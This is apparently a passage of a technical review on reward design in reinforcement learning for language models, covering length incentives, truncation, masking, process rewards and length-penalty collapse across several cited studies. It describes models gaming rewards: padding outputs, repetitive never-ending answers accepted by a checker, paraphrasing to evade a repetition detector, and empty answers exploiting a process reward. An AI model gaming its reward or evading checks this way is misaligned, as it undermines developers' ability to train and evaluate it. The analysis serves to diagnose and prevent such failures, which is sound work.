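In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter model in five subjects. For Claude Code, choosing the checkpoint with the best proxy score instead of the final one raised average results over three seeds by 1.4 to 3.2 points in every subject. These gains are similar in size to the variation between seeds. Even with this selection, the mathematics score was 61.0%, below the 65.3% measured before training. For the other agent, Codex, the final checkpoint had the best proxy score.

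Choosing the highest score from many checkpoints also exaggerates the result. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the developer tests each on 500 questions. If the errors are independent, the highest measured score will average about 53.4%. The developer should choose the checkpoint on one set of questions, report its accuracy on another, and apply the same rule to the control. The developer should also report the final checkpoint's accuracy, so that readers can see if performance collapsed after the chosen checkpoint.

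An earlier checkpoint may be good enough to use but still collapse if training continues from it. Dong and colleagues found that returning to earlier checkpoints or changing the training batches did not prevent another collapse. Wang could not restore collapsed agents by changing the reward's schedule or weight, or the training structure, but removing the added reward early, while the agents were still improving, did prevent collapse. A developer who resumes training therefore needs to start from a checkpoint saved before the decline and remove the cause.

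## When outputs stop ending

In the invented log, 14% of outputs ran to the length limit after the developer rewarded checking. Rewarding each token, step or turn can have the same effect, because a longer output contains more of them. Whether a model gets more reward by never finishing depends on the reward for each further token, the reward for finishing, and the number of tokens left before the limit.

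### The price of stopping

Suppose each further token earns $c$, finishing earns $S$, and $n$ tokens remain before the limit. Stopping now earns $S$, and writing to the limit without finishing earns $cn$. Continuing therefore pays when

$$n > \frac{S}{c}$$

With $c = 0.01$ and $S = 1$, the threshold is 100 tokens. Under a limit of 8,000 tokens, stopping at token 500 would add 1 point to the reward, while continuing to the limit would add 75.

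$S$ is an average, so it depends on the problem. If a correct answer earns 1 and the model solves a problem 10% of the time, finishing earns an average of only 0.1 and the threshold falls to ten tokens. The incentive to keep generating is strongest on the hardest problems, so truncation may appear there first.

The model would get even more reward by padding its answer and finishing just before the limit. But it cannot count tokens reliably, so padding risks truncation. If padding adds $m$ tokens and raises the chance of truncation by $q$, it increases the expected reward when $cm > qS$. With the same numbers, 50 tokens of padding add 0.5 to the reward, so padding is worthwhile if it raises the chance of truncation by less than 50 percentage points.

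Discounting later rewards by γ per token, as in the bicycle example, would limit the gain. Even if the output never ends, a reward of $c$ per token then totals at most $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 for $c = 0.01$ and γ = 0.99. Training for language models often sets γ to 1, so only the length limit bounds the total. Capping the added reward at $B$ per output also works, because an output that runs on then gets at most $B$, and finishing is better whenever $S > B$. On the problem with a 10% success rate, $B$ would have to be below 0.1.

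### Leaving truncated rollouts out of training

Some developers exclude truncated rollouts from the update, which is called masking. They do this because a truncated rollout may contain sound reasoning that was cut off by the length limit, and counting it as wrong makes the model less likely to reason that way again. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who introduced DAPO, report that masking made training more stable and raised accuracy. They rewarded the model for correctness, with no reward for each token or step.

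Masking also changes what the model is training for. For one prompt, let $F$ be the set of outputs that finish. If the program calculates advantages from finished rollouts only, the average update follows the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid F] = \frac{\sum_{y\in F}\pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)}{\sum_{y\in F}\pi_\theta(y)}$$

The masked average is the average reward among the outputs that finish, regardless of how many do. Suppose a model always finishes and is correct 60% of the time. If half of its wrong answers turn into endless outputs, the masked average rises from 0.60 to 60/80 = 0.75, although the model solves no more problems.

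The order of the calculation also matters. In the following group, a correct answer adds 1 to the reward, each token adds 0.001, and the limit is 1,000 tokens. The columns show each rollout's reward minus the group mean under four rules for handling the truncated rollout.

| Rollout | Keeps its token reward | Scores 0 | Masked before averaging | Scores 0, masked after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
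| Correct, 300 tokens | +0.175 | +0.425 | +0.133 | +0.425 |
| Correct, 700 tokens | +0.575 | +0.825 | +0.533 | +0.825 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.625 | −0.375 | −0.667 | −0.375 |
| Truncated, 1,000 tokens | −0.125 | −0.875 | none | none |

If the truncated rollout keeps its token reward, it does better than a wrong answer that finished. Masking before averaging has a similar effect, because the update lowers the probability of the wrong answer but doesn't act on the truncated rollout. Masking after averaging keeps some pressure to finish, since the advantages of the three finished rollouts add up to +0.875. Without masking, the update lowers the probability of the truncated rollout directly, and much more strongly if that rollout scores 0 than if it keeps its token reward. Under all four rules, the 700-token answer does better than the 300-token one, so none removes the incentive to pad.

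This is an incentive, and training may end before a model responds to it. A developer who wants to keep masking can train with and without it at the same λ and compare the truncation rates.

### An agent that kept inspecting the film

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) report that an added reward coincided with a large rise in unfinished work. They trained agents to edit film trailers, using 797 tasks built from 49 films and their released trailers. The four types of task were choosing shots (Content Selection), ordering them (Narrative Sequencing), trimming them (Rough Cut), and adding dialogue, music and transitions (Fine Cut). The agent had up to 100 turns to inspect frames, analyse sound and run programs. It had to save its result in a named file, and a missing or invalid file earned 0.

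They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, for 50 updates, with 16 tasks per update and eight rollouts per task. The main reward scored the final edit between 0 and 1. The process reward for each turn was the average of three ratings by another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave +1 for new, relevant information, 0 for routine file operations and −1 for errors.

One run used only the outcome reward. Another added the process term with a fixed weight of 0.5. In a third, the weight was 0.5 until update 20, then fell to zero by update 30 and stayed there. The table shows results on 81 tasks from six films that were not in the training data, with four attempts at each task. The last two rows are for self-distillation, which uses no reward.

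| Training | Overall score | Truncated | Turns | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 1.5% | 41.7 | 61.4 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.3% | 45.1 | 52.2 |
| Process term, fixed weight | 0.334 | 44.1% | 82.4 | 165.8 |
| Process term, decayed weight | 0.447 | 6.2% | 56.9 | 99.5 |
| Self-distillation, reference answers | 0.277 | 1.5% | 41.1 | 62.5 |
| Self-distillation, suggestions | 0.044 | 0.0% | 11.8 | 19.3 |

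With the fixed weight, about 143 of 324 attempts ran out of turns, context or output tokens, compared with one under the outcome reward alone. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often did not commit to a result. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

The effect depended on the task. Each cell below gives the score and then the average number of turns.

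| Task | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Decayed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 / 22.3 | 0.821 / 34.8 | 0.482 / 70.4 | 0.804 / 31.6 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 / 15.3 | 0.500 / 32.3 | 0.46 / 84.6 | 0.552 / 52.5 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 / 21.8 | 0.356 / 37.7 | 0.276 / 85.1 | 0.348 / 54.3 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 / 87.2 | 0.201 / 65.4 | 0.239 / 84.9 | 0.293 / 75.7 |

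(The fixed-weight score for Narrative Sequencing can be calculated from the overall score and the other three.) On Content Selection, the agent trained with the fixed weight scored 0.482, compared with the 0.478 it would have scored by selecting every available shot.

Fine Cut is the exception, because the process term raised its score even with the fixed weight. The untrained agent already used 87 turns on these tasks, so the term did not lengthen its work. On the other three types, the fixed weight increased the agent's turns from between 15 and 22 to between 70 and 85. Zhao and colleagues' judge rated 16.7% of the untrained agent's Fine Cut turns good and 35.8% bad, and individual rollouts mixed the two much more than on the other tasks. An outcome reward gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage, so scoring turns separately may have helped more here. Most of the decayed run's overall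 lead over the outcome reward comes from Fine Cut.

Each row is a single training run, and all runs use the same seed, so the four attempts per task measure only variation in sampling. The decayed run started from the fixed run's checkpoint at update 20, which makes it a fairly clean test of removing the term, but one branch is not enough to tell how often removal works. The decayed run's truncation rate also did not return to that of the run trained on the outcome reward alone.

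In self-distillation, a frozen copy of the initial model acts as a teacher. The teacher is given extra information, and the student learns to match its token probabilities. When the extra information was reference answers, the student barely changed. When it was a suggestion from Gemini 3.8 Flash for each turn, the student quit after about 12 turns and scored 0 on Fine Cut. This run had no truncated rollouts but the worst score of all, so a low truncation rate doesn't prove that training is going well. Its average gradient norm was 1.177, compared with 0.084 with reference answers, but Zhao and colleagues did not establish whether the larger norm caused the failure.

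### Why the turn scores may have discouraged finishing

It is tempting to apply the $S/c$ rule here and conclude that the agent took extra turns to collect extra points. The process term did not work that way. For turn $t$ of rollout $i$, the advantage was

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the usual group-normalised outcome advantage, $r_{i,t}$ is the turn's process score, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at that turn number across the task's rollouts. The process advantages at each turn number therefore average zero, and the program does not add the scores of later turns to earlier ones. A rollout does not accumulate points by lasting longer.

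A possible interpretation from Zhao and colleagues is that looking at more frames and reflecting more often helps early in training, but under a fixed weight the agent later overdoes both and uses up its turns.

The formula suggests a more specific mechanism, which they did not test. Suppose that at turn 20, seven of eight rollouts inspect new footage and score +1, while the eighth submits its finished edit. Under the judge's rules, a valid file does not earn credit by itself, so suppose that submitting scores 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.354, which gives the finishing turn a process advantage of −2.47. If half the rollouts succeed and half fail, a successful rollout has an outcome advantage of +0.94. The finishing turn's total is then

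$$0.94 + 0.5\times(-2.47) = -0.30$$

The update makes finishing less likely at that point, even though the edit succeeded. At update 25 of the decayed run, λ was 0.0625, which would make the same total +0.79. Decay can work here because the program applies λ after normalising the process scores.

A direct test would be to remove the process term from the finishing turn alone and keep λ at 0.5. If truncation stayed near 44%, something else would be causing it.

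### Summed steps and the lowest step

A process reward that does add up over steps comes much closer to the $S/c$ rule. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a reward model to score each step of a mathematical solution and compared two ways of using the scores. In the usual way, the credit for a step is the sum of its own score and all later ones. In their method, PURE, the credit is the lowest score from that step onward, and steps after the worst one get nothing:

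$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

Here $w$ is the position of the worst step and $n$ is the number of steps. In practice, they use a smooth approximation that weights each score, with almost all the weight on the lowest.

If a solution's steps score 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2, their sum is 0.8 and their minimum is −0.2. Adding three easy steps that each score 0.6 raises the sum to 2.6 but leaves the minimum at −0.2. An additional step cannot raise the minimum, so padding does not increase a reward based on it. Averaging the scores is a weaker remedy because adding an easy step that scores above the current average still raises the average.

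With summed credit, training collapsed at step 25, both with process rewards alone and when a tenth of the problems also had a correctness reward. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to their reward model scoring planning steps highly, which taught the trained model to plan without solving anything. The outputs left the task unfinished, though Cheng and colleagues do not describe them as endless.

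Training with minimum-form credit remained stable for more than 200 steps. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best checkpoint scored 49.3 with process rewards alone, 48.3 with correctness rewards alone, and 53.3 with process rewards and, on a tenth of the problems, correctness rewards. Of the 5-point gain over correctness alone, 4.5 points come from AMC23, a test with 40 problems, so the gain is less certain than it looks. With process rewards alone, the model also began to exploit the reward at step 270, this time by giving empty or irrelevant answers.

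The way the program subtracts a baseline can also reward the model for using more or fewer steps. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the other rollouts' average score per step, $b$, from each step. A solution with $k$ steps then loses $kb$ in total, so each further step changes the total by $-b$. This rewards extra steps if $b$ is negative and fewer steps if $b$ is positive. The model learned to use fewer steps by writing the entire solution without the blank lines that the program used to separate steps, which produced a single step many tokens long. Subtracting a baseline for each token, scaled by the maximum length, avoided this.

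They compared four ways of estimating advantages with minimum-form credit:

| Estimator | Result in training |
|---|---|
| RLOO | stable, and their final choice |
| GRPO | similar to RLOO |
| PPO's value network | slower at first, slightly steadier in the last 50 steps, about 30% more time per update |
| REINFORCE++ | a spike around step 220 |

All four performed about equally well before step 150. Each has only one curve, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer any of the first three. Changing from summed to minimum-form credit mattered far more than changing the estimator.

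### Repetitive answers that the checker accepted

A separate collapse in PURE did involve endless outputs. It happened when Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with minimum-form credit and doubled the process rewards. They logged truncation and repetition separately for answers the checking program marked correct and those it marked wrong.

1. Until step 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, and training was unaffected.
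2. At step 361, the first truncated and highly repetitive answers appeared among those marked correct.
3. At step 365, rewards and accuracy fell sharply.
4. Length, truncation and repetition continued to rise until about step 380.

Each training step made one update, so the collapse took fewer than five updates from the first visible sign. A developer who saves a checkpoint every 50 steps and looks at the curves once a day would notice the collapse only after it had happened.

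A truncated answer can pass the check if the correct result appears before the repetition starts. In terms of the earlier rule, the model has then received $S$ without stopping, so the main reward no longer favors stopping. The limit in these runs was 8,192 tokens, so if the result appeared at token 500 and the rest was repetition, 94% of the tokens reinforced by the correctness reward would be repetition.

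Cheng and colleagues conclude that these falsely accepted answers caused the collapse. The timing supports them, but when they tested the idea by giving such answers a correctness reward of 0, it did not help much. They explain that the model switched to forms of repetition their detector missed, such as repeating an idea in slightly different words. That is plausible, but the accepted answers could still have been an early symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. The doubled process reward, which stayed in place after the relabelling, could also have caused it.

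The detector checks the output for identical passages. A simpler rule would mark any answer without an end token as wrong, and rewording repeated text would not avoid it. However, this rule would miss a repetitive answer that ends just before the length limit.

### Moving the reward to the end token

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, observed runaway length with a reward on every token. This was their only reward apart from a KL penalty, so it was not an added term, but a developer who adds a reward of this kind faces the same risk. They first trained a model to imitate good answers. They then rewarded each token by how much more likely it was under that model than under the original one:

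$$r_j = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{imitation}}(y_j)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y_j)}$$

Nearly every token received a reward of zero or more, and the end token received no special reward. Outputs kept getting longer, and their quality declined. The fix was to add up the token rewards and assign the total to the end token. According to Zhang and colleagues, this stopped the uncontrolled growth by removing the incentive for excessively long outputs.

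That explanation is incomplete, because the total is the same in both versions. With γ = 1, even the advantages should be the same. PPO builds them from one-step errors:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V$ is the value network's estimate of the reward still to come. Let $G_t$ be the reward that the tokens before position $t$ have earned. If the program pays everything at the end, that amount is still to come, so the correct value rises from $V(s_t)$ to $V(s_t) + G_t$. The one-step error becomes

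$$\big[V(s_{t+1}) + G_{t+1}\big] - \big[V(s_t) + G_t\big] = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which is what it was before. The fix must therefore have worked through errors in the value network or some other difference between the runs. If the network's estimates start too low, for instance, each rewarded token looks better than expected, and the model learns to write more of them. With the reward at the end, that error affects mainly the last tokens.

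Longer outputs therefore still receive more total reward after the reward is moved. If the average reward is 0.05 per token, an output of 200 tokens receives 10 points and one of 1,000 tokens receives 50. The published results suggest that answers kept getting longer, but more slowly. AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares answers, reports a plain win rate, which tends to favour long answers, and a length-corrected one. In one comparison, Llama-3-8B's plain win rate rose from 14.3% to 23.5% while its corrected win rate fell from 19.7% to 19.2%.

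The printed formula also rewards truncated outputs, because it assigns the total reward at either the end token or the last token of the output. A developer who copies the method should reward only outputs that contain an end token and consider dividing the total by the number of tokens.

### Length rewards that favour long wrong answers

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward that varies with output length along a cosine curve. Correct answers earn more when they are shorter, while wrong answers lose less when they are longer, to encourage the model to think for longer about problems it cannot yet solve. Outputs that reach the length limit get a separate penalty.

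The effect of this reward depends on accuracy. Suppose correct answers earn from 1 for the shortest down to 0.5 for the longest, and wrong answers earn from −1 for the shortest up to −0.5 for the longest. If a model is correct with probability $p$ at any length, moving from the shortest to the longest answers changes its average reward by

$$-0.5\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5 - p$$

A model that is right less than half the time gets a higher reward for longer outputs, even if its answers don't improve. At 28% accuracy, it gains 0.22 points.

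In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, Le, Do and colleagues (2025) tried a cosine reward on models with up to a billion parameters. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, solved 27.8% of the school math problems in GSM8K before training. In the run they show, its outputs reached the 200-token limit early in training and stayed there, while its rewards for correctness and format did not rise.

The incentive above fits this run but can't fully explain it. On AI-MO, a set of harder problems, the same model with the same kind of reward wrote shorter answers, even though lower accuracy should have strengthened the incentive to write longer ones. On GSM8K, the final checkpoints over three seeds solved 29.4% of the test problems, slightly more than before training, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. None of the three can have ended far below its starting point, so the growth to the length limit was either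 temporary or reduced test accuracy only slightly.

Yeo and colleagues found that models eventually exploited the length reward by repeating themselves on hard problems. They added a penalty for repeated token sequences, which worked best when applied to the repeated tokens instead of the whole output. A penalty on the whole output also lowers the probability of the sound reasoning that came before the repetition. Basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a developer has to add the token penalties after computing it.

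If each token adds $c$ to the reward and each repeated token subtracts $d$, verbatim repetition lowers the total reward once $d$ exceeds $c$. With $c = 0.01$, a penalty of 0.02 is enough in theory. Text that repeats an idea in new words still receives the full $c$, which is how Cheng and colleagues' model evaded their detector. The trailer agents had a similar loophole, because their judge could penalize a turn for repetition only if the agent had run the identical command three times in a row with the same result. The penalty therefore works best alongside a change that stops rewarding length. It also needs an exception for text that must repeat, such as tables and code.

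### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Change to make | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores add up | Use the lowest score, or cap the total | The lowest score prevented an early collapse in PURE |
| Added reward goes to truncated outputs | Pay it only if the output has an end token | Arithmetic |
| Masking removes the cost of not finishing | Score truncated rollouts 0 and keep them, or mask after averaging | Arithmetic |
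| Finishing scores worse than another useful turn | Drop the process term on the finishing turn, or decay its weight to zero | Decay worked in one run; the rest is untested |
| The checker accepts answers that never end | Require an end token for a correct mark | Untested; a repetition filter did little |
| Every token earns a reward | Pay at the end token and divide by length | Payment at the end slowed growth in one study; dividing is arithmetic |
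| Long wrong answers lose less | Give wrong answers the same score at every length | Arithmetic |
| The model repeats itself to gain length | Penalise the repeated tokens | Helped with a cosine reward |

The developer of the invented checking reward would start with the end-token rule, because it adds no overhead and covers both rewards. But the checking reward can still add up to 0.5 points at λ = 0.5. On a problem the model solves 10% of the time, an output full of checks that ends just before the limit scores higher on average than a real attempt with no checks. The developer would therefore also cap the checking reward after two or three checks.

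A penalty for long outputs would counter all of these causes to some extent. It makes $c$ smaller or negative, but if $c$ is too far below zero, an empty output is penalized least.

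## When outputs become too short

A length penalty can shrink outputs until the model stops doing the task, even if the penalty is far too small to outweigh the reward for a correct answer. This happens because GRPO cancels an added term's weight in any group where the answers are all wrong or all correct.

### A tiny penalty at full strength

Suppose a model gives four wrong answers to one question, with 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens, and the reward subtracts β for each token. An answer of length $\ell_i$ earns $-\beta\ell_i$. The group's mean reward is −500β and its standard deviation is 258β, so the advantage is

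$$A_i=\frac{-\beta\ell_i+500\beta}{258\,\beta}=\frac{500-\ell_i}{258}$$

Normalizing the rewards cancels the length-penalty coefficient β, so the advantages from shortest to longest answer are +1.16, +0.39, −0.39 and −1.16 for every positive β. The longest answer loses 0.8 points at β = 0.001 and 0.0008 points at β = 0.000001, but the update is the same. Both updates make the 200-token wrong answer more likely, including the end token that ends it at that length.

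Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the same cancellation for groups where every answer is correct. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the small constant that many programs add to the denominator, but this constant does little to prevent the cancellation. A constant of 0.0001 halves these advantages only when β is as low as 0.0000004 per token.

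In a mixed group, a small length penalty barely changes the advantages. If the 600-token answer were correct and β were 0.00001, they would be −0.49, −0.50, +1.50 and −0.51. The danger therefore depends on how many groups are uniform. With 16 rollouts, a problem the model solves 20% of the time gives an all-wrong group 2.8% of the time, compared with 44% at the 5% success rate considered earlier.

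This could start a feedback loop. All-wrong groups make answers shorter, shorter answers solve fewer problems, and more groups become all wrong.

### A sweep of the penalty on wrong answers

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* tested whether penalizing wrong answers causes collapse, which it defines as very short reasoning with a lasting loss of accuracy. The experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt and a limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens. Correct answers earned a brevity bonus of up to 0.3 in every run of the sweep, and the runs differed only in β, the weight on the length of wrong answers. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy and average token count. Before training, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

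| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
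| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

Every run with a penalty on wrong answers collapsed, even when the penalty was 30 times weaker than the brevity bonus (β = 0.01). The paper concludes that the penalty's presence matters regardless of its size, as expected from the cancellation.

The sweep alone is weak evidence for this. Four of the five runs collapsed, including one without the penalty. Even if the penalty had no effect, there would be a 40% chance that the only run that didn't collapse was one of the two at β = 0. The second run at β = 0 also followed almost the same path as the run at β = 0.01, and the run with the largest penalty took the longest to degrade.

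### The printed reward has the opposite sign

The paper's derivation gives wrong answers a reward of $-\beta\ell$, as in the example above, but its tables of reward formulas print

$$-\beta\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

where $L$ is the token limit. This penalises short wrong answers more than long ones. At β = 0.1, a wrong answer with 200 tokens gets −0.098 and one with 800 tokens gets −0.090, so the longest answer in the all-wrong group would get the advantage of +1.16. If the program used the printed formula, all-wrong groups pushed the model towards longer answers, and the proposed loop cannot explain the collapse.

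The next table shows which lengths each printed formula favours. GRPO-LEAD and ReCut are published length rewards. GRPO+LP subtracts up to 0.3 for length, whether or not the answer is correct.

| Reward | Among correct answers | Among wrong answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | no preference | no preference | stable |
| β = 0 | short | no preference | one of two runs collapsed |
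| β = 0.01 to 0.10 | short | long | collapsed |
| GRPO-LEAD | short | no preference | collapsed |
| ReCut | short | long | collapsed |
| GRPO+LP | short | short | collapsed |

Only GRPO+LP matches the derivation. Going by the printed formulas, the rewards in the collapsed runs all favor short correct answers. The paper reports that all eight methods whose reward for wrong answers varies continuously with length collapsed, compared with one of six others. The eight must include GRPO-LEAD, although its formula gives every wrong answer the same reward of −1.

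The formulas may be misprinted, in which case the loop remains a possible cause. The training code would show whether they are. A developer who copies the reward can check its sign by scoring two wrong answers of different lengths.

The derivation also wrongly claims that advantages grow without limit as the answers in an all-wrong group approach the same length. Advantages stay bounded because the differences in reward shrink along with the standard deviation. The paper's calculation for two answers gives an advantage of size 1 for any difference in length, and in a group of 16 no advantage can exceed 3.75. The problem is that the pressure to shorten answers doesn't weaken as their lengths become more similar.

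This may also explain why penalties with a fixed threshold were stable in these experiments. Once every answer is under the threshold, they all get the same reward, and the penalty stops pushing the model toward shorter answers. The paper attributes the stability to the zero slope of a threshold penalty, but a policy gradient never differentiates the reward with respect to length.

### Correct answers can shrink too far

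Setting β to 0 removes the length signal from all-wrong groups but leaves it in all-correct ones, where GRPO cancels the weight of the brevity bonus in the same way. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, every answer is correct in 44% of groups of 16.

Lowering the weight can't protect every correct answer in these groups, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) therefore aims only to keep a top-scoring answer of average length from getting a negative advantage. Even this can fail when every answer is correct.

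The β = 0 run that did not collapse had also degraded more than its 4.4-point loss on MATH-500 suggests. At step 1,200, its accuracy on OlympiadBench was 33.2%, down from 55.3% before training and close to the 32.5% of the collapsed GRPO+LP run. It solved 3 of 30 problems on AIME 2025, down from 9.

The remedy in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, called ACOER, gives no length reward to wrong answers and adapts the bonus for correct ones:

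$$R=1+\alpha_t\,\frac{\log\big(1+5(1-\ell/B_t)\big)}{\log 6}$$

The budget $B_t$ is 85% of a moving average of the lengths of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The weight $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.02 and rises by 2% at a time, up to 0.5. If training accuracy falls by 2 points or more over a 100-step window, the weight drops by 5% at a time instead.

ACOER reached 88.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before training. Accuracy on OlympiadBench stayed at 55.3% with 46% fewer tokens, but accuracy on the hardest MATH-500 problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These figures come from a single run, and one of the two runs with the simpler β = 0 reward also met the paper's standard for stability. The results therefore don't yet show that ACOER prevents collapse.

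Lowering $\alpha_t$ doesn't ease the pressure to shorten answers in groups where every answer is correct, because GRPO cancels $\alpha_t$ there. With a fixed length limit, the linear bonus gives every saved token the same value, although the paper argues that small savings become worth more as answers get shorter. Their value rises because the budget shrinks. The printed formula is also undefined for any correct answer more than 2% longer than the moving average, because the logarithm's argument becomes negative. The program must handle these answers in a way the formula doesn't show.

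A length penalty is safer if it covers only part of the output and stops once that part is gone. Chang and colleagues penalise only what a model writes after it first reaches its final answer. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, this text made up about 40% of the reasoning, and the first answer matched the final one in 95.8% of cases on MATH-500. Their training more than halved the length of outputs from two models and raised average accuracy. The penalty does not directly reward cutting the reasoning that leads to the answer, but it depends on finding the sentence where the model first reaches that answer. The model they trained to find it chose exactly the right sentence 66.4% of the time, and most of its errors were only slightly off.

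### Comparing correct answers only with each other

In *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the explanation for lost accuracy is the way a combined reward mixes correctness and length. Suppose correct answers earn $1-\gamma\ell$ and wrong ones earn 0. Let ρ be the share of correct answers in the group and $\bar L$ their average length. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a correct answer's advantage is

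$$(1-\rho)-\gamma\,(\ell_i-\rho\bar L)$$

Peng and colleagues argue that this formula should compare an answer's length with $\bar L$, but compares it with $\rho\bar L$, which is lower because wrong answers contribute no length. They call this dilution of the length baseline and argue that it penalises correct answers too heavily. They also object to using the same γ for every problem, since it can suppress reasoning that hard problems need and still leave padding in answers to easy ones.

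The dilution argument is less convincing after rearranging the formula:

$$(1-\rho)(1-\gamma\bar L)-\gamma\,(\ell_i-\bar L)$$

Length is now compared with $\bar L$, and wrong answers affect only the first part, the advantage of being correct. With γ = 0.0002 and an average of 2,000 tokens, a correct 3,000-token answer gets +0.25 if a quarter of the group is correct, −0.05 if three quarters are, and −0.20 if all are. Long correct answers are therefore most likely to be penalized on easy problems. *Think Twice* derives a threshold that agrees with this.

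Their method calculates the length advantage separately:

1. Measure how far each correct answer's length lies from the average of the correct answers, in standard deviations.
2. Convert this distance to a score between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, so that longer answers score higher.
3. Subtract the average score of the other correct answers.
4. Multiply by the share of correct answers in the group, which weakens the pressure on hard problems.
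5. Subtract β times the result from the advantage for correctness.

Wrong answers get no length advantage. In the opening example's group of four, with β = 0.3, the correct answers with 300, 400 and 900 tokens get total advantages of +0.39, +0.37 and +0.24, and the wrong answer gets −1. The plain length penalty with λ = 1 gave the 900-token answer −0.225. Because the method doesn't divide the total by the group's standard deviation, β keeps its effect in all-correct groups. Longer answers in those groups still get negative advantages, and dividing lengths by their own standard deviation still magnifies small differences in length.

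Peng and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,470 competition problems. The table gives accuracy and average token count on easy problems (GSM8K) and hard ones (AIME 2025).

| Training | DeepSeek-R1, GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1, AIME | DeepScaleR, GSM8K | DeepScaleR, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% / 1,683 | 21.9% / 12,158 | 86.9% / 1,700 | 31.1% / 8,301 |
| Correctness only | 85.1% / 1,921 | 25.0% / 11,202 | 87.2% / 1,424 | 30.8% / 7,994 |
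| Linear penalty, GRPO | 76.1% / 421 | 23.3% / 10,160 | 77.2% / 224 | 27.5% / 6,437 |
| Separate length advantage | 85.0% / 1,211 | 26.5% / 9,616 | 86.9% / 672 | 29.8% / 6,109 |

The linear penalty did the most damage on the easy problems, as expected from the rearranged formula. DeepScaleR's answers on GSM8K shrank to 224 tokens, and its accuracy fell by nearly 10 points. The separate advantage avoided this while still saving many tokens. But only the linear penalty used GRPO, so GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may account for part of the difference.

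An ablation gives more direct evidence on the two faults. With the same penalty strength on easy and hard problems, accuracy on AIME fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, which supports scaling by difficulty. When Peng and colleagues included wrong answers in the length comparison again, accuracy barely changed, but outputs became longer, rising from 3,248 to 3,973 tokens on MATH-500. If dilution penalised length too heavily, outputs should have become shorter. They attribute the increase to a weakened efficiency signal, the opposite of their original complaint. The paper reports no repeated training runs, and AIME has only 30 problems.

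Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a similar diagnosis in *DRPO*, based on an example where a length penalty gives a long correct answer a negative advantage, as in the group of four. Their method gives every correct answer a positive weight, with larger weights for shorter answers. On GSM8K, it shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's outputs by 77% with a 1.1% loss in performance, while the next-best method shortened them by 68% with a 4.3% loss.

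Even with a positive weight, a long correct answer can become less likely if training raises the probability of short answers faster, because probabilities have to add up to 1. DRPO also replaces GRPO's objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of treating correct answers separately.

### A plain cutoff with a better optimiser

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite, that models lose accuracy because of poor optimisation and that a simple length penalty is good enough. Their penalty is truncation. An answer earns 1 if it is correct and no longer than 4,000 tokens, and 0 otherwise. DLER combines this cutoff with three changes to GRPO.

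With batch normalisation, the program subtracts each group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling under GRPO. With batch normalisation, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points higher at a similar output length. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to biased advantages, since truncation makes rewards vary more. Their proof is wrong because it treats the average of 1/σ as increasing with σ, the standard deviation, but the experimental result doesn't depend on the proof.

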